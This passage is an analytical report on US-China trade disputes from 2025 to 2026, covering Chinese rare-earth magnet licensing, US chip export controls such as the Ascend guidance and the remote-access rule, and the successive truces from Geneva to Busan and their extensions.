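Chinese magnet exports to the United States also fell further than exports to other countries. In May, the United States received 8 percent of its March volume, while the rest of the world received 25 percent. Had it kept its March share of Chinese magnet exports, about 11 percent, it would have received about 136 tonnes instead of 46. By June, after American and Chinese negotiators had met again in London, the United States and other countries were both back to 60 percent of their March volumes. This pattern is the strongest sign in the data that politics affected the flow of licences.

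But the fall has other possible explanations. American importers faced tariffs of 145 percent until 14 May, which may have led some to delay orders. The monthly figures do not separate the days before the truce from those after it, and a shipment that MOFCOM licensed in mid-May may have left China in June. The 90-tonne shortfall could also reflect a few large orders. Because the customs code covers all rare-earth magnets, some of the fall came from inspections of magnets that did not need a licence.

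Other countries also faced delays, which suggests that much of the problem was not specific to the United States. The Indian vehicle maker Bajaj Auto said that China had approved none of the more than 30 applications companies had made for shipments to India. Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, attributed some of the delay to officials "working through their new system", Mining Weekly reported. Customs data would look much the same whether the licensing office was overloaded or deliberately slow. Telling the two apart would require the dates and outcomes of individual applications for each destination.

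### The American restrictions of late May

In the last week of May, the United States imposed new restrictions of its own. According to Reuters, US officials ordered a wide range of companies to stop shipping goods to China without a licence, and revoked some licences that companies already held. The products included:

- electronic design automation (EDA) software, the programs used to design chips, and chemicals for making them
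- ethane and butane, which are gases used as fuels and raw materials for chemicals
- machine tools and aviation equipment.

The aviation restrictions affected engines for COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also announced that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students.

Several accounts describe these steps as retaliation for the rare-earth controls. Trivium China's analysts, writing for the Sinica Podcast, linked the restrictions on EDA software and jet engines to the controls, and Axios' *U.S., China reach "framework" to activate Geneva trade deal* (2025) did the same for the visa decision. White House adviser Stephen Miller came close to confirming this publicly on 30 May, when he said that China's failure to meet its obligations "opens up all manner of action" and that future steps would resemble the crackdown on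 student visas, according to Transport Topics.

The published Geneva text forbade neither the chip guidance nor these restrictions. But the restrictions made it harder to argue that US controls were purely about national security and therefore outside trade negotiations, since ethane, for example, has little obvious military use. CSIS considered it new for the United States to use controls on China that it seemingly intended to be temporary.

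### Did the chip guidance cause the slow licensing?

Shipments of the seven controlled elements stopped in April, Zawya reported. Shortly before the truce, the mining companies MP Materials and Lynas said that no magnets containing medium or heavy rare earths had left China since 4 April, according to S&P Global. The Wall Street Journal attributed China's slow licensing to the US warning about Huawei chips, according to Blockworks, but that warning came later and cannot explain how the slowdown began.

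The guidance could still have stopped MOFCOM from speeding up, but the evidence for this is suggestive and thin. Caixin reported that three Chinese magnet makers had received licences for customers in Europe and North America by 15 May. On 24 May, SMM (2025) counted six licensed magnet makers, whose approved destinations were mainly Europe, Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea. This could mean that MOFCOM gave American buyers lower priority after the guidance came out. But documents described in Wong's *US-China deal no relief for firms* show that a US-based magnet buyer was already facing slow approvals in the week of the truce.

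The question is hard to resolve because BIS issued the chip guidance on 13 May, a day before China's deadline for acting on its countermeasures. That left almost no time to see how MOFCOM would have behaved without it. The guidance was the first new measure after Geneva. The rare-earth licensing predated Geneva, and China's alleged breach was a failure to relax it. The American restrictions on EDA software, engines and ethane came later, so they cannot explain why licensing was slow in mid-May.

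If the Journal's explanation is correct, the United States helped provoke the delay it complained about, and China withheld licences in response to an American policy. Withholding them for that reason would be hard to reconcile with MOFCOM's description of the licensing as an ordinary security control.

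## What the later agreements did about chips and rare earths

The two governments never settled who was right about Geneva. They bargained over the disputed measures instead, first in London and then at a series of meetings that ran into November 2026. If a government made new concessions to get something, that is some evidence that it didn't think the other side already owed it. But a government short of magnets may also make new concessions for something it believes it was already promised.

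### London, June 2025

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June 2025. Trump said afterwards that there should be no more questions about rare earths. In the Chinese account, Xi said China had carried out the Geneva agreement and asked the United States to remove its "negative measures".

Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed a framework that neither government published, so its terms are known from each government's own description. In late June, MOFCOM said China would review and approve export applications that met its legal conditions, and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictions in return. Within a week, on 2 and 3 July, the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirements for EDA software and ethane, and allowed GE Aerospace to resume engine shipments to COMAC. Trump had already said that Chinese students could continue to attend American universities.

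China kept the April licensing requirement and promised only to process applications under it. The Wall Street Journal reported that China also limited licences for American manufacturers to six months, which would let it reopen the matter. The United States kept the Ascend guidance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Chinese negotiator Li Chenggang both described the framework as a way to implement the Geneva consensus. This supports the American complaint, because China's main task under the framework was to approve export licences. That is hard to reconcile with the view that rare earths had nothing to do with Geneva. But the American task was to lift export controls, which a US official had told Reuters were outside the Geneva deal. The best American answer is that the restrictions the United States lifted all dated from after the joint statement, so Washington could trade them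 away without conceding that Geneva had forbidden them.

### The H20 reversal

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to stay within the 2023 US limits. In April 2025, a month before Geneva, the US government began requiring a licence for it anyway. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences. Lutnick told Reuters that the chip was part of the deal over magnets. Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 controls had been a negotiating chip in both Geneva and London.

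Bessent's remark is the closest thing to public evidence that chip controls came up in Geneva, but it does not show that the United States made the promise on which China's complaint depends. He was explaining a contested decision two months after the talks, and negotiators can discuss a subject without committing to anything. His remark also concerned the H20, an American chip for sale to China, whereas the Ascend guidance is about Chinese chips. Still, the remark makes it hard for the United States to claim that it kept export controls out of the talks entirely.

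The US eased its chip controls further in the following months. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule dated 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

### Stockholm, August 2025

The joint statement after the Stockholm talks extended the tariff truce by 90 days, to 10 November 2025. It repeated China's duty to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures "as agreed" in Geneva, and did not mention rare earths, chips or export controls.

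By then the two governments had argued for more than two months about what the countermeasures clause covered. They could have defined "countermeasures" but left the wording unchanged. Magnet exports to the United States had recovered by July, so Washington could renew the clause without first getting Beijing to accept its reading.

### The autumn escalation and the Busan deal

On 29 September, BIS introduced the affiliates rule. The Entity List had previously restricted mainly the companies named on it. The new rule extended the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. For example, if a listed Chinese firm owned 60 percent of a parts maker in Vietnam, the parts maker would now face the restrictions too.

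On 9 October, MOFCOM announced much wider rare-earth controls, which added five elements to the original seven and covered more processing equipment and technology. Some goods made outside China would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This requirement resembles the American foreign direct product rule. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff.

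The affiliates rule came two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, much as the Ascend guidance had followed the Geneva talks in May, and each government again blamed the other for the escalation.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It also cut its fentanyl duty from 20 to 10 percent.

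According to the White House, China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers. A general licence can cover repeated shipments, so the magnet factory in Baotou might need one licence for its American customer instead of three. The White House described this as the "de facto removal" of China's controls, although the April requirement legally remained in place.

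The White House listed these mineral terms separately from China's promise to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures. This slightly supports the Chinese reading, because the general promise would have been enough if the Americans had been sure that "countermeasures" included rare-earth licensing. The support is only slight because they may have listed the terms separately just to avoid another argument like the one after Geneva.

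### The truce in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Greer said they had not discussed chip controls in Beijing. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Beijing and Washington meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

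On 31 May, BIS again published guidance on its existing chip rules. It had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and some companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a rule from November 2023 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. Exporters have therefore needed a licence since then to send these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

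Beijing criticised BIS's 2026 guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). The disagreement was much like the one over the 2025 Ascend guidance, in which BIS had put companies on notice of probable violations that they might not otherwise have known about. The American defence was stronger this time because BIS was restating a requirement already in the regulations.

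On 23 September, Bessent announced that the Busan truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of 10 November 2026. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he added that China was keeping its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that Beijing welcomed the extra time.

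China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China prolonged waivers from its export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies, among other measures. It also kept restrictions suspended for 11 American firms on its Unreliable Entity List and 16 on its export control list. MOFCOM had first suspended restrictions of this kind two days after the Geneva statement, so the least disputed part of the countermeasures clause was still in effect 18 months later.

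### What the courts did to the Geneva tariffs

The American side of the Geneva tariff deal lost its legal basis in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Both the "reciprocal" tariff and the fentanyl duty had been imposed under that law.

For the $1 million shipment of Chinese goods, the duties that Trump had imposed under IEEPA since the start of 2025 changed as follows:

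- after Geneva: $100,000 + $200,000 = $300,000
- after Busan: $100,000 + $100,000 = $200,000
- after the ruling: nothing, although the older duties still apply and Washington can impose new ones under other laws.

China still charges its 10 percent tariff and could reinstate the other 24 percentage points in January, but the United States can no longer use IEEPA to do the same. AsiaOne reported that China's tariff commission noted Washington's intention to replace the lost tariffs with new ones under Section 301, the law on unfair trade practices, and said it might adjust China's tariffs in response. The two governments could easily disagree over whether such a replacement would break the truce, because the Geneva text limited particular executive orders and not the overall level of American duties.

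### The November rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule on access to American AI chips through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

BIS had taken the position since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore still rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made four main changes:

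- **Data centres.** Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
- **Five countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary.
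- **Factories.** Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the strictest controls.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally rescinded it, 18 months after announcing that it would.

The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores almost 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

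China accused the United States of departing from an agreement, though not specifically the Geneva one. MOFCOM said the rule deviated from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry said it ran counter to "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). As in 2025, neither ministry named a promise that the rule had broken.

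Domestic politics is one possible explanation for the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) also describes pressure from members of Congress who thought the existing controls were full of loopholes.

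The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and produced little on trade. China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed to draw up a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the May summit. The ministry's account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) pointed out.

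The next day, Greer said that China would have to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider extending the truce again, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). Reuters reported, in the article AsiaOne carried, that shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Magnet exports to the United States recovered in the summer of 2025, but in March 2026 they were well below their March 2025 level.

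### Is the Ascend guidance still in force?

The Ascend guidance still appears to be in force. BIS does not seem to have withdrawn it, and none of the known deals with China included it. BIS is also not publicly known to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. The guidance may nonetheless have deterred companies from using the chips, which Lichtenbaum described as its purpose.

The November rule seems to leave the guidance intact. BIS amended ten parts of the export regulations in that rule, but not Part 736, which contains General Prohibition 10. The guidance also depends on the foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

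In May 2025, the Malaysian company could avoid the legal risk of Huawei's Ascend chips by buying from Nvidia. Since November 2026, Nvidia's advanced chips have also needed a licence to reach it. The company can lawfully buy them if BIS approves, but it now has to wait for an American decision whether it chooses Huawei or Nvidia.

| Disputed measure | Date | Traded away? | Status in early December 2026 |
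|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare-earth licensing | 4 April 2025 | Partly: China promised easier licences | In force |
| US licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Partly: Washington agreed to grant licences | Eased, not abolished |
| Ascend guidance | 13 May 2025 | No | Apparently in force |
| US restrictions on EDA software, jet engines and ethane | Late May 2025 | Yes, in London | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
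| US affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | Suspended, in Busan | Original stay ended on 9 November 2026; formal extension unclear |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | 9 October 2025 | Suspended, in Busan | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US clarification on China-based firms | 31 May 2026 | No | Licence requirement in force |
| US remote-access rule | 19 November 2026 | No | In force |

### The dispute over trading export controls

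Critics of these deals argue that bargaining over export controls undermines the reason for having them. The US government restricts AI chips because it says they could strengthen China's military. If a president can exchange such a restriction for magnets, either the danger was smaller than the government had said or he accepted the danger for the sake of trade. Allies whom Washington asks to adopt matching controls may draw the same conclusion. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said after the November rule that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Tang reports that some senators want Congress to be able to review licences for selling advanced chips to China.

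The best reply is that rare earths are also a security matter. American weapons and factories need rare-earth magnets, and a government can reasonably give up a lesser security benefit for a greater one. Most of the controls Washington traded away in London were also only a few weeks old, and ethane was never much of a military concern. This defence is less convincing for the H20. The government restricted that chip on security grounds in April 2025 and agreed to license it three months later, although the chip had not changed.

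Supporters of linkage can cite the recovery in Chinese magnet exports to the United States in June and July 2025, after Washington had imposed the new restrictions and then agreed to lift them. Exports to other countries also recovered, so part of the increase probably came from MOFCOM working through its backlog. But exports to the United States rose faster, as one would expect if the bargain had worked.

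However, China can use the same method and has had some success with it. Its October 2025 controls helped it obtain the suspension of the affiliates rule, which BIS had adopted to stop listed companies from evading restrictions through subsidiaries. China also has reason to deliver slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said of the Chinese in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Eighteen months after Geneva, Greer was still asking for rare earths.

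Washington could try to separate temporary restrictions that it imposes as leverage from lasting ones that it refuses to discuss. Other governments would need some way to tell them apart, and the November rule shows why that is hard. BIS presented it as a security measure but issued it just before a summit. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council wrote the rule with the Treasury, whose secretary leads the trade talks with China.
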